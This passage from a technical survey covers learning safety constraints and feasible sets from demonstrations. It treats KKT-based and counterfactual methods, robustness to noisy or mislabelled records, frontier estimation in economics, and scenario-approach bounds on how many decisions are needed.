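The inner set is the guaranteed safe set, and the outer set is everything except the guaranteed unsafe set. Both guarantees again depend on the true unsafe set having the assumed shape.

Suppose the observer knows that the pillar is a single box with sides parallel to the axes. The box must contain all the positions already certified as unsafe, so it must contain the smallest box around them. This raises the certified share of the pillar from 43% to 50%.

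The observer learns even more about where the robot can go. The pillar includes positions just below (1.7,1.3) but not (1.7,1.3) itself, so its top must be at x2 = 1.3, and everything above that is outside the pillar. The start and goal are also safe, so the pillar must lie between x1 = 1.5 and x1 = 1.9. On a grid, the observer could have certified only the cells the robot visited as safe.

To check a state, the observer adds the condition that the state is unsafe and uses the solver to search for a consistent θ. If there is none, the state is guaranteed safe. If there is one, the observer repeats the test with the condition that the state is safe, and if this has no solution, the state is guaranteed unsafe. If both tests have solutions, the state is undecided.

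A planner needs whole regions, and the observer cannot test infinitely many states. Chou and colleagues start from a guaranteed unsafe state and search for the nearest state that is safe under some consistent θ. They measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. If the nearest such state is at distance ε, every state closer than ε is guaranteed unsafe, which gives a cube around the starting state. A similar search gives cubes of safe states. If the true unsafe set is a single box, the guaranteed unsafe set is also a box, so the observer can find each side by repeatedly halving an interval. In six dimensions, this takes 12 searches, one per side.

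In one experiment, the method learned a six-dimensional box of limits on the position and orientation of a robot arm's hand from seven optimal demonstrations. In another, it learned limits on a quadcopter's three angular velocities from two such demonstrations. In both experiments, every state it certified was classified correctly, and the certified regions matched the true ones almost exactly. However, the researchers had supplied the constraint's correct shape and chosen informative demonstrations.

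In *DEMONSTRATE*, Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the 2019 method in a system that turns written commands into robot arm movements. They did not know the cost function, so they proposed learning it first from demonstrations that the unsafe region did not affect, and then learning the constraint from demonstrations that had to avoid that region. In simulation, the arm succeeded in 60% to 94% of attempts, depending on the task, and collisions caused failures in up to 10%. The tests did not measure the accuracy of the learned constraint separately. Because the method treats trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstration as unsafe, an error in the learned cost function could make it label a safe trajectory unsafe.

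### Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

A driver may go round a lake on the left without realising that the route on the right is shorter. The driver's route is only locally optimal, meaning that small changes would not improve it. An observer who assumes it is the best route overall would wrongly conclude that something blocks the route on the right.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, avoid this error by using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which locally optimal solutions satisfy under standard assumptions. If the constraints have the form gi ≤ 0 and hj = 0, the solution must satisfy all of them, and there must be multipliers λi and νj such that

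∇c + Σ λi∇gi + Σ νj∇hj = 0

λi ≥ 0 and λi gi = 0 for every i

Here ∇c is the gradient of the cost. The conditions mean that if a small change to the trajectory would reduce the cost, some constraint must prevent that change. Because λi gi = 0, an inequality constraint can prevent it only if the trajectory is at that constraint's limit.

In the pillar example, moving the middle position down from (1.7,1.3) would shorten the path. The step limit of 0.25 does not prevent this, because the robot's steps are only 0.224 long, so the unknown constraint must have a horizontal boundary at (1.7,1.3). But the conditions do not determine what lies below that boundary, and an infinitely thin wall would explain the demonstration as well as a pillar would. The guaranteed unsafe area therefore falls from half of the pillar to zero. A second demonstration through (1.7,1.1) would help, because a single box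 that touches both points must fill the space between them.

The observer now searches for θ and the multipliers together, using a mixed-integer linear program whose binary variables record which side of the unsafe set each state touches. The definition of the guaranteed sets and the tests for extracting them are unchanged. When the program contains products of θ and the multipliers, Chou and colleagues replace each product with a new variable. This can allow extra values of θ, which may make the guaranteed sets smaller but cannot make them wrong.

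If the demonstrations are globally optimal, the KKT conditions can never certify more unsafe states than a complete list of lower-cost trajectories would. In practice, they can certify more than the sampling method does, because no sample of those trajectories is complete. In a test with a simulated quadcopter, the observer had to find 23 parameters from six demonstrations. The KKT program took 19.4 seconds and learned the obstacles better than the sampling method, although only the sampling method was given the exact cost function. But the KKT method needs equations for the dynamics, whereas sampling needs only a simulator. The KKT method also loses its guarantee if the demonstrations are not quite locally optimal, because no general rule links the extra cost of a demonstration to the size of its KKT violations.

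The observer can also treat unknown weights in the cost as extra variables and certify only what holds for every possible weighting. How much it can certify depends on the range of behaviour that the weights allow. In one example, with two weights that could be negative, the observer could certify nothing, because the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path longer. With 20 weights that all had to be positive, the observer recovered the safe and unsafe sets exactly.

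*Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) considers a robot whose controller corrects unsafe actions. It uses the KKT conditions to infer the constraint from the difference between the intended and corrected actions.

### Learning without known dynamics or a known shape

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extend these ideas to robots whose dynamics the observer does not know, and represent the constraint with a neural network. The observer still needs to know the reward that the demonstrator maximised. Their method, CF-KKT (counterfactual KKT), works as follows:

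1. Train a model of the dynamics on the demonstrations.
2. Take a short window from a demonstration, 24 steps in the main experiments, and randomly change its actions.
3. Use the model to predict the reward of both the changed and the original actions, adding an estimate of the future reward from the state where each one ends.
4. If the changed actions score higher, treat the predicted trajectory as unsafe.
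5. Train the constraint network to label the demonstrations safe and the predicted trajectories unsafe, while also penalising violations of a simplified version of the KKT conditions.

The future reward matters because a robot can gain speed for 24 steps and then fall over. Zhang and colleagues prove that a higher score implies a constraint violation if the demonstration is globally optimal and both the dynamics and the future reward are exact. The method uses learned estimates of both, so a higher score is only evidence of a violation.

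The main test compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, on five simulated walking and running tasks with 50,000 steps of demonstrations each. ICSDICE had another 200,000 steps of less expert behaviour. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps and the share of CF-KKT's inferred unsafe trajectories that actually contained an unsafe state.

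| Task | Hidden limit | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Inferred trajectories truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 100% |
| BlockedAnt | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 100% |
| BlockedHopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 92% |
| HalfCheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 95% |
| Walker_ls | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 100% |

CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97%, though the reward was sometimes lower. It learned the constraint without unsafe data, but the researchers then trained the robot's policy on the additional recordings, using the learned constraint to filter out steps it labelled unsafe. The results therefore do not show how well a robot would perform without those recordings.

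In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions as a share of their combined area. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE averaged 0.43. For each method, they labelled the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so this comparison measures how well the method ranks positions but not whether it puts the boundary in the right place.

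Further tests on the walking and running tasks showed that the method needs both the inferred unsafe trajectories and the KKT penalties. When trained only on the unsafe trajectories, the network rejected every step in the additional recordings. With only the KKT penalties, it accepted too many steps in four of the five tasks. The full method accepted somewhat fewer steps than the true constraint in all five, but some of those it accepted were still unsafe.

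An observer who uses a neural network gives up the guaranteed sets. Training produces one network, and the observer has no practical way to check whether every other network that fits the data would give a state the same label. Even with such a check, the observer could certify only the visited states as safe, because a sufficiently flexible network can label an unvisited state either way. The trained network also may not fit all the data, because training penalises mistakes on the demonstrations without forbidding them.

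The method also penalizes states that may be safe. A higher score implies at least one violation, but training raises the network's average score over the whole predicted trajectory. In BlockedHopper, about a quarter of the states on these trajectories were safe, and only 8% of the first predicted states were unsafe. The full KKT conditions made training unstable, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the links between time steps. A network that satisfies the simplified conditions may not make the demonstrations optimal.

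An observer who knows the shape of the constraint can combine a learned dynamics model with the earlier parametric approach. Zhang and colleagues tested this with one demonstration per task and proved that, under certain regularity conditions, small errors in the model cause only small errors in the estimated parameters. The true lower limit on position was −3 in both HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt, and they estimated −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for BlockedAnt. The BlockedAnt estimate errs on the side of caution by excluding safe positions between −3 and −2.05, but the method does not guarantee that its errors will be cautious.

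## Handling noisy decisions that violate the constraints

Real records contain mistakes, and a single mistake can put infeasible points in the inner set or leave no set that fits the data. The right way to repair the estimate depends on the kind of mistake.

| Fault | Example | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A sensor reads 2.3 when the robot is at 2.2 | Shifts the hull and the cuts | Allow for the largest possible error |
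| Execution error | A robot aims for 2.2 but stops at 2.3 | Shifts them too, and future decisions will also miss | Allow for the error twice |
| Wrong label | A clerk files a rejected plan as approved | Can add any amount of infeasible area to the hull | Find the record, or limit how many there can be |
| Suboptimal choice | A driver takes a longer route than necessary | Makes the cuts too tight but leaves the hull correct | Loosen the cuts |

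A record at 2.3 looks the same whether the sensor misread, the robot overshot or someone mislabelled it, so the observer needs other information to decide how to correct it. Repeated readings of a known position show how large measurement errors are, and comparing commands with the positions reached does the same for execution errors. The observer can estimate how many labels are wrong by asking the decision-maker to review a sample of old decisions.

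### How much damage one record can do

Suppose a clerk adds (2.6,1.1) to the five feasible decisions in the running example, although this point exceeds the true limit of 2.2 on x1. The hull gains a triangle with corners (2,1), (2,2) and (2.6,1.1), which raises the hull's area from 1 to 1.3. About 0.133 of the added 0.3 is infeasible.

A single false record can enlarge the hull without limit. A false record at (2 + h, 1.5) raises the hull's area to 1 + h/2, so typing 22 instead of 2.2 for x1 would raise it to 11. No number of correct records can offset the false one, because the hull contains every record.

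The accepted decision (2.6,1.1) satisfies all three optimality cuts, so checking them does not reveal the error. The contradiction comes from the rejected decision (2.4,1.2), which lies inside the enlarged hull, so no convex set can contain all six accepted decisions and exclude it. If the observer deletes the accepted decisions one at a time, only deleting (2.6,1.1) removes the contradiction. So if there is just one mistake, it is either that record or the rejection. The observer cannot tell which from the data and has to check both records.

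### When errors have a known limit

Suppose each recorded decision is qi = pi + ei, where pi is the true feasible decision and ei is an error from a known set E, which is bounded and includes its boundary. In the running example, let E contain all errors of up to 0.1 in each coordinate. The points certain to lie in the hull of the true decisions are

eroded hull = all x such that x + e is in the recorded hull for every e in E

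To prove this, suppose first that x is in the eroded hull but not in the true hull. Then in some direction u, x lies further out than every true decision, so u·x > u·pi for every i. Let e* be the error in E that reaches furthest in that direction. For every i,

u·(x + e*) > u·pi + u·e* ≥ u·pi + u·ei = u·qi

So x + e* lies further out than every recorded decision and cannot be in the recorded hull, which contradicts the assumption. Every point in the eroded hull is therefore certain.

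Now suppose x is not in the eroded hull. Then x + e is outside the recorded hull for some e in E. Every record could have had this error, in which case the true hull is the recorded hull shifted by −e, which does not contain x. So no point outside the eroded hull is certain to be in the true hull.

If the observer assumes only convexity, the eroded hull is the new inner set. In the example, it is the square from 1.1 to 1.9 in each coordinate, and the certified area falls from 1 to 0.64. The second half of the proof also shows that the worst case is an error shared by all the records, such as one from a miscalibrated sensor, so learning that the errors were identical would not enlarge the inner set.

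An observer who has the hull's inequalities can erode it by tightening each one. If errors are at most r in each coordinate, a·x ≤ b becomes

a·x ≤ b − r(|a1| + … + |ad|)

Without the inequalities, an analyst can run the membership program at every corner of the box of possible errors around x. This takes four runs with two variables, but 16,384 runs with the 14 measures in the radiotherapy study.

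The optimality cuts move outwards by the same rule. In the example, the lower limits on x1 and x2 fall from 1 to 0.9. The limit on x1 + x2 rises from 4 to 4.2, because each coordinate might be off by 0.1. The area of the outer set rises from 2 to 2.88, and the area of the undecided region rises from 1 to 2.24. If the decision-maker may also have missed the optimum, the observer adds the margin for suboptimality to the margin for noise.

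Execution errors require a second erosion. Suppose a robot aimed for feasible positions but missed each by up to 0.1. The first erosion gives positions that are certainly feasible. To be sure of reaching one, the robot has to aim at least 0.1 inside the edge in each coordinate, which leaves a square with an area of 0.36.

Erosion does not repair a wrong label. With (2.6,1.1) among the records, the eroded hull still includes (2.3,1.2), which is infeasible.

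### When errors have no limit

Many noise models, including the normal distribution, allow errors of any size, so no point is certain to be feasible. For any point x, some possible errors would put all the true decisions in a small cluster far from x, and the feasible set could be just that cluster. The cuts also disappear, because no finite margin is sure to be wide enough. Such errors may be extremely unlikely, but the definitions of the inner and outer sets don't depend on probability.

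The observer can instead choose a limit that the errors will probably not exceed. Suppose the errors in each coordinate are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single coordinate is wrong by more than 0.1 only 4.6% of the time. But five decisions have ten coordinates, and the chance that at least one is wrong by more than 0.1 is 37%. The observer has to raise the limit to 0.14 to be 95% sure that none of the ten errors exceeds it, which reduces the certified area to 0.52.

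With 500 decisions, the limit would have to be 0.20. The margin grows with the amount of data because the hull depends on the most extreme records, and a larger sample usually contains larger errors. An observer who trusts the noise model can avoid this by calculating how likely each point is to be feasible.

### Allowing for wrong labels

If at most r of n accepted decisions have the wrong label, at least one group of n − r records contains no mistakes. A point that lies in the hull of every group of n − r records is therefore certainly feasible. With r = 1 and the six records that include (2.6,1.1), the overlap of the six five-record hulls has an area of only 0.147. For the original five records, allowing for one wrong label leaves a single point, (1.5,1.5).

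Most trimming methods keep more area by deleting the least typical records and treating the rest as correct. In the example, deleting the record furthest from the average removes the false record, (2.6,1.1). But if the false record were (2.3,1.5), the same rule would keep it and delete (1,1) or (1,2), both of which are correct. Deleting records also weakens any statistical guarantee based on the sample.

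Trimming can also help when the observer has to infer the objective. *Quantile Inverse Optimization* (Shahmoradi and Lee, 2019) gives an example with a known square feasible set and four decisions near its top right corner. With the usual method, the observer infers that the decision-maker was maximising x2. Moving two of the decisions by 0.1 in each coordinate, or adding one outlier, changes the inferred objective to maximising x1. An observer who used that objective to make an optimality cut would then bound the wrong variable.

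One method scores each candidate objective by a quantile of its errors, so the decisions that fit worst have no influence. The user has to decide in advance what share of the decisions to ignore.

### Penalising violations

Instead of deleting records, the observer can let the fitted set exclude some accepted decisions at a price. Suppose they only want an upper limit b on x1, and choose it to minimise

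b + λ × (total amount by which accepted decisions exceed b)

The values of x1 in the six records are 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2 and 2.6. Lowering the limit b by a small amount reduces the objective by that amount, but adds λ times that amount for every record above b. If λ is above 1, the best limit is 2.6. If λ is between 1/3 and 1, the best limit is 2, because it is worth excluding one record but not three. If λ is below 1/3, the limit falls below 2 and excludes correct decisions.

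With this penalty, the size of the error in the false record does not affect the limit. If its x1 were 26 instead of 2.6, the limit would still be 2. Many programs penalise squared violations instead, which makes the result sensitive to outliers again. With λ = 1, a squared penalty gives a limit of 2.1 when the false value is 2.6, but 25.5 when it is 26.

### Robust frontiers in economics

Economists have the same problem when they estimate what firms can produce. The free disposal hull is the smallest set with free disposal that contains every observed plan. Data envelopment analysis (DEA) adds convexity, which gives Varian's inner bound. A single false record can enlarge either set without limit.

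Cazals, Florens and Simar (2001), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, propose a frontier that does not have to contain all the data. For a firm with a given output, the order-m frontier is the expected value of the lowest input among m firms drawn at random from those that produce at least as much. As m grows, the frontier approaches the free disposal hull, so a larger m gives more weight to the most extreme firms. The paper applies the method to the labour used by about 10,000 French post offices.

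The same idea can be applied to outputs. Suppose ten steel plants each use at most 15 units of energy and produce 4, 5, 6, ..., 13 tonnes, but someone types 130 instead of 13. The free disposal hull now implies that 15 units of energy are enough for 130 tonnes. The order-5 frontier, the expected highest output among five plants drawn at random, rises from 11.8 to 59.7 tonnes, which is better than 130 but still too high to be useful.

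Daouia and Gijbels, in *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling*, prove that one bad record can move an order-m frontier arbitrarily far, whatever the value of m. They compare it with the order-α frontier, a quantile defined as the output that a share α of the plants do not exceed. The order-m frontier is the mean of the highest output among m random plants, and the order-α frontier is the median of that highest output when α = (1/2)^(1/m).

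For m = 5, α is about 0.87, and the order-α frontier is 12 tonnes with or without the typing error. A second error of the same size would make the order-α frontier break down, after which it can be less resistant to outliers than the order-m frontier. The order-m frontier is also more precise when the data are clean. Daouia and Gijbels therefore recommend computing both, since a large gap between them can reveal an outlier.

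Stochastic frontier models take a different approach and describe each firm's output as

output = frontier output + noise − inefficiency

DEA treats every shortfall as inefficiency, which *Stochastic Nonparametric Approach to Efficiency Analysis* calls "often a heroic assumption". In a stochastic model, a plant that makes 12 tonnes could have a frontier of 13 and have wasted one tonne, or have a frontier of 11 and have gained one tonne by luck. The observer can separate inefficiency from noise only by assuming something about their distributions, for example that noise is symmetric while inefficiency only lowers output. According to Cazals and colleagues, the observer also has to assume a formula for the frontier.

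Each remedy gives up something different:

| Remedy | What the observer has to know | What the result no longer guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Eroding the hull | The largest possible error | Nothing, if the limit is right |
| Overlapping hulls with r records left out | The largest possible number of wrong labels | Nothing, if r is right |
| Deleting unusual records | How many to delete | That the remaining records are correct |
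| Penalising violations | The price of a violation | That the set contains every correct record or only feasible points |
| Order-m frontier | m | Protection from one very large error |
| Order-α frontier | α | That the set includes the best real plans, such as the 13 tonnes above |
| Stochastic frontier | The form of the frontier and of both distributions | Anything, if those forms are wrong |

### Averages estimated from a few runs

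CoCoRL must handle noise even when every demonstrator is safe, because the observer usually has to estimate the demonstrators' feature expectations from a limited number of runs. Lindner and colleagues show that if each demonstrator's estimated total for each cost is at most ε above the true value, every policy in the estimated hull exceeds each threshold by at most ε. This holds because an average of the estimates is at most ε above the average of the true values.

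For this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem requires more than

d log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

runs from each of k demonstrators, where d is the number of features, m is the number of constraints and γ is the discount factor. But the proof leaves out a square when it applies a standard inequality. With the square restored and a tighter range for the costs, the number of runs is

log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

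The published number is smaller than this whenever d is below 1/(1 − γ). For example, suppose there are four features, four constraints and 200 demonstrators, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, and the observer accepts an excess of 0.5. The discounted total of a cost can be at most 10. The theorem then requires about 770 runs from each demonstrator, while the corrected formula requires about 1,940, and few human drivers will repeat the same task that many times.

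Even with enough runs, the policies may exceed the thresholds slightly. To rule this out with high probability, Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a confidence region around each estimate. The observer then certifies only the points that lie in the hull no matter where the true values are within their regions. Sember calls the set of these points the guaranteed hull in *Guarantees concerning geometric objects with imprecise points*. The eroded hull is the special case in which all the regions have the same size and shape.

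If the regions are boxes, the observer can build one ordinary hull for each type of corner and take their overlap. In the plane, this means four hulls, one of which uses all the lower left corners. The number of hulls doubles with each extra feature. The overlap can be empty if the regions are large, as they are likely to be when the observer has seen each policy only once or twice.

### Imperfect human drivers

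The margin for nearly optimal decisions also applies to trajectories. A trajectory is certainly unsafe only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost, c, by more than this margin. If the margin is large, few trajectories meet this condition and the observer learns little.

Chou and colleagues tried to keep more of the evidence in a test where people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated every trajectory with a cost below 0.9c as certainly unsafe. Between 0.9c and c, the probability that a trajectory was unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0, so a trajectory with a cost of 0.95c had a 0.5 probability of being unsafe.

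Each grid cell then has a value between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that it is unsafe. The values are 0 along the demonstrations, and for every cheaper trajectory

sum of the values of the cells visited ≥ probability that the trajectory is unsafe

The program finds the smoothest map that meets these conditions, which are weak. For example, if a trajectory has a 50% chance of being unsafe and crosses ten unvisited cells, a value of 0.05 in each cell is enough.

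The resulting map had the largest error in any of the paper's experiments, which Chou and colleagues expected because some trajectories might be mislabelled. The map is also not guaranteed to err on the side of caution. Even the "certainly unsafe" labels depend on the assumption that people drove well. If a driver's route had a cost c that was 20% higher than necessary, the best safe route would have a cost of 0.83c, and the method would label it certainly unsafe.

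### Fitting a region by minimising a loss

Ren and colleagues do not compute an inner or outer set. They fit a single feasible region that can change with an input s, such as the day's prices and demand:

region = all points A(s)z + b(s) with z in Z

Z is a fixed shape chosen by the observer. The matrix A(s) stretches and rotates it, and the vector b(s) moves it. The matrix and vector both change linearly with the input s. If Z is a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of corners, the region is the convex hull of points that move as s changes. The model is more flexible when Z has more corners.

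The observer chooses A and b to minimise the average of one of two losses:

- The predictability loss is the distance from the observed decision to the nearest decision that is optimal for the fitted region.
- The suboptimality loss combines how far the observed decision is outside the region with how much worse it is than the optimum.

Suppose the fitted region is the unit square from the running example, the objective is to maximise x1 + x2, and the observed decision is (2.1,1.8). The optimum is (2,2), so the predictability loss, which is the distance between the two points, is about 0.22. The suboptimality loss instead uses how far the decision lies outside the square, which is 0.1, and how far its objective value falls below the optimal value, which is also 0.1. Both losses are zero exactly when the observed decision is optimal for the fitted region.

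With this method, unlike with the hull, errors in different records can cancel out. Ren and colleagues tested this on a diamond-shaped feasible set in the plane, adding normally distributed noise to the decisions. The observer knew the set's shape but not its size or position. They measured how far the fitted model's decisions were from the true optimum. With the predictability loss, this error fell from 0.03 with 100 samples to 0.0017 with 500 and zero with 1,000. With the suboptimality loss, it was still 0.07 with 1,000 samples.

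More data did not help when the observer chose too simple a shape. In a five-dimensional test, the region needed at least five corners. With four corners, the error was 0.97 for both 100 and 200 noisy samples, and about as large without noise.

Ren and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated power system with three plants, five regions and five transmission lines. The observer saw the costs, the demand and each plant's output, but not the flows between regions. The researchers trained the models on 100 decisions and tested them on another 200. In the table, "distance from operator" is the predictability loss on the test decisions, and "violation and extra cost" is the suboptimality loss of the model's own decisions in the true system. Lower values are better for both.

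| Model, trained with the predictability loss | Distance from operator | Violation and extra cost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 corners | 3.20 | 0.83 | 569 s |
| 6 corners | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1,160 s |
| 9 corners | 1.58 | 0.69 | 592 s |
| 3 corners, region can only be scaled and moved | 3.36 | 0.34 | 0.3 s |
| Quadratic cost, no constraints learned | 2.58 | 0.63 | 2.5 s |
| 9 corners, general-purpose solver | 6.66 | 0.77 | 1,800 s (time limit) |

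The quadratic cost did better than the flexible region with three corners on both measures in the table, although the paper describes it as much worse than the other methods. Adding corners brought the predictions closer to the operator's decisions, but the restricted region had the lowest combined violation and extra cost. So a model that imitates an operator closely can be a worse guide to what is feasible. The data contained no noise, so these losses come from the models and the difficulty of fitting them.

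On a larger system with 14 regions, the predictability loss was 0.83 with one corner and 0.43 with two. The paper reports a loss of 2.58 for the quadratic cost, but all four figures it gives for that cost, including the training time, are identical to those for the smaller system. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison with the quadratic cost is unreliable.

In the last test, the observer knew the plants' capacities and had to work out which of the ten possible lines between the five regions existed. The method took 23.5 seconds, whereas checking all 1,024 possible networks would have taken about 45 minutes. The fitted network matched every training decision with zero loss, but it had four lines instead of the true five. An operator who used it to plan for a new pattern of demand could be wrong about which flows were possible.

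## How many decisions are enough

An observer can claim that every point in an estimated set is feasible, and that the next decision will probably fall inside it. For a convex hull, the first claim holds if the feasible set is convex and the labels are correct, regardless of how many decisions were observed or how they were chosen. Only the second claim is statistical, because it depends on how decisions arise.

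In the running example, every point in the unit square is feasible, so a planner who picks a plan from the square can be sure it will be feasible. But if new decisions were spread evenly over the true set, about 40% would fall outside the square. This matters to anyone who uses the square to predict decisions or flag unusual ones, and to anyone deciding whether to collect more records.

### Estimates with a fixed number of limits

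Suppose the observer wants only an upper limit on x1 and sets it to the highest of N recorded values. An estimate's miss rate is the probability that a new decision falls outside it. If the decisions are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the miss rate exceeds ε only when all N values fall in the lowest 1 − ε of that distribution, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. With 59 decisions, the probability that the miss rate exceeds 5% is just under 5%.

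The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. The violation level ε is the highest miss rate the observer will accept, and it also sets the level of caution. The confidence 1 − β is the probability of drawing a sample that gives a miss rate of at most ε.

The scenario approach extends this to any convex fitting problem with m parameters. Each recorded decision constrains the parameters, because the fitted set must contain it. A support constraint is one whose removal would change the solution, and a convex problem with m parameters has at most m of them. For the smallest box around points in the plane, the parameters are the box's four limits, and a decision gives a support constraint if removing it would shrink the box.

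Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, start with problems that always have exactly m support constraints. Take any m of the N decisions, and let V be the miss rate of the set fitted to them alone. These m decisions determine the final set if the other N − m all fall inside it, which has probability (1 − V)^(N−m). Exactly one group of m determines the final set, and every group is equally likely to be that one. So

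C(N, m) × E[(1 − V)^(N−m)] = 1 for every N ≥ m

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m decisions from N. Only one distribution of V satisfies all these equations, the one in which V is at most α with probability α^m. From this they obtain the exact result:

P(miss rate > ε) = sum of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) for i = 0, …, m − 1

The right-hand side is the probability that an event with probability ε happens fewer than m times in N attempts. The left-hand side can only be smaller for problems with fewer support constraints, so the formula is an upper bound for all convex problems. The box can have fewer support constraints because a single decision can have both the highest x1 and the highest x2.

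A simpler condition is also sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m)

For the two-dimensional box with β = 10⁻⁶, the two formulas give:

| Highest accepted miss rate | Decisions, binomial formula | Decisions, simpler formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 205 | 357 |
| 5% | 418 | 713 |
| 1% | 2,126 | 3,564 |

The required number of decisions, N, grows slowly as the confidence level rises. At a 5% miss rate, the binomial formula requires 153 decisions for 95% confidence and fewer than three times as many to reduce the chance of a bad sample to one in a million. N grows faster as the miss rate ε falls, in proportion to 1/ε.

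Neither formula shows whether the points in the box are feasible. A low miss rate doesn't show this either, because the whole plane would have a miss rate of exactly zero. If the decisions are spread evenly over the true set of the running example, the box approaches the rectangle with x1 between 1 and 2.2 and x2 between 1 and 3 as more are observed. The box's miss rate falls towards zero, but 30% of the rectangle's area is infeasible.

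In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they applied the scenario approach to unknown objectives. Their observer knows the constraints and learns the weights of the objective. The basic guarantee counts a prediction as correct if the expert's choice is among the best actions under the learned objective, so an objective under which many actions tie for best can score perfectly. They fix this by choosing weights far from any that produce ties. They also prove that, for the estimators they study, the error cannot shrink faster than in proportion to m/N.

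### Why a convex hull is different

A convex hull has no fixed m, because its corners are its parameters and a new decision outside the hull can add another corner. If all the decisions lie on a circle, every one is a corner, however many there are.

*Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) uses this case to show how badly the observed fit can mislead. The hull contains every recorded decision, so its error on the data is zero. But a new decision on the circle falls outside the hull unless it repeats an old one, so the miss rate is 100%. The first claim still holds. If the recorded decisions are feasible, so is everything in their hull, and the hull of 100 evenly spaced points covers 99.9% of the disc.

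The number of corners gives the average miss rate directly. Draw N + 1 independent decisions from a continuous distribution and hold one out at random. It lies outside the hull of the other N exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all N + 1. So

expected miss rate with N decisions = expected number of corners with N + 1 decisions ÷ (N + 1)

This leave-one-out identity goes back to Efron (1965). *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) states it in terms of volume, which is equivalent when the decisions are spread evenly. The same argument shows that a box in the plane has an expected miss rate of at most 4/(N + 1), which is just under 1% for 418 decisions. The 5% guarantee is higher because it has to hold for almost every sample, not just on average.

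Zhao et al. (2024) bound the miss rate using the expected number of facets instead. This bound becomes loose in higher dimensions, where facets can far outnumber corners.

### Bounds from the observed number of corners

The identity uses the expected number of corners, which the observer does not know. Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, prove a bound that instead uses the number of corners in the observed sample. They call any rule that reduces a dataset to a smaller one a compression. Keeping only the corners of the decisions is a compression, and the corners are enough to rebuild the hull.

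Their main condition is that discarding any decisions outside the compressed set must leave that set unchanged. Corners satisfy this, since deleting an interior point does not move the hull. If v of the N decisions are corners, then with confidence 1 − β the miss rate is at most the value of ε that solves

(β/N) × sum of [C(j, v)/C(N, v)] (1 − ε)^(−(N−j)) for j = v, …, N − 1 = 1

The left-hand side increases with ε, so the observer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. If every decision is a corner, the bound is 1, as it must be in the circle example.

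| Decisions | Corners | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound with β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 3.3% | 5.2% |

The first row is the running example, where five decisions give almost no assurance about where the next one will fall. In the second row, dividing β by 50,000 adds only about two percentage points to the bound, which illustrates Campi and Garatti's point that much higher confidence loosens the bound only slightly.

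If no decision has a positive probability of recurring, a matching lower bound also holds, and v/N converges to the true miss rate. Rounded doses and standard settings can break this condition, and then only the upper bound holds. The observer may delete duplicates to speed up the hull computation, but N should still count every independent record.

In 2026, Garatti and Campi asked how quickly the gap between the bound and v/N could shrink. They proved that the miss rate is at most

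v/N + max(1, 2 ln(1/β))/√N

which removes a logarithmic factor from the earlier rate. This is a result about very large samples. With 1,000 decisions, 18 corners and 95% confidence, it gives 21% instead of 3.3%, and Garatti and Campi note that their new choice is typically worse for moderate N.

Using the observed count can also improve the bound for problems with a fixed number of parameters. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) notes that the binomial bound can be quite conservative when there are few support constraints, but that finding the relevant count typically takes time exponential in N. For convex problems, *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox, computes both the count and the resulting bound. Counting the corners of a hull is easier because the observer runs the membership program only once for each distinct decision, to test whether that decision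 lies in the hull of the others.

### The price of discarding samples

An observer may want to drop a few extreme decisions because they look like errors or because a tighter estimate would be more useful. Doing so weakens the guarantee about new decisions.

Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, calculate this price for convex problems with m parameters. If the observer discards r decisions, the condition becomes

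C(r + m − 1, r) × sum of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) for i = 0, …, r + m − 1 ≤ β

The sum is larger because the observer has already seen r decisions fall outside the set. The factor in front pays for the freedom to choose which decisions to drop after looking at the data. The bound holds whatever rule the observer uses to choose them. For the box, with ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, the number of decisions required is:

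| Decisions discarded | Factor for choosing them | Decisions required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 418 |
| 1 | 4 | 491 |
| 10 | 286 | 931 |

Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, show that this bound is not tight and obtain a better one for discarding decisions in rounds. For the box, each round would remove the decisions that determine its four sides and then refit the box to the rest.

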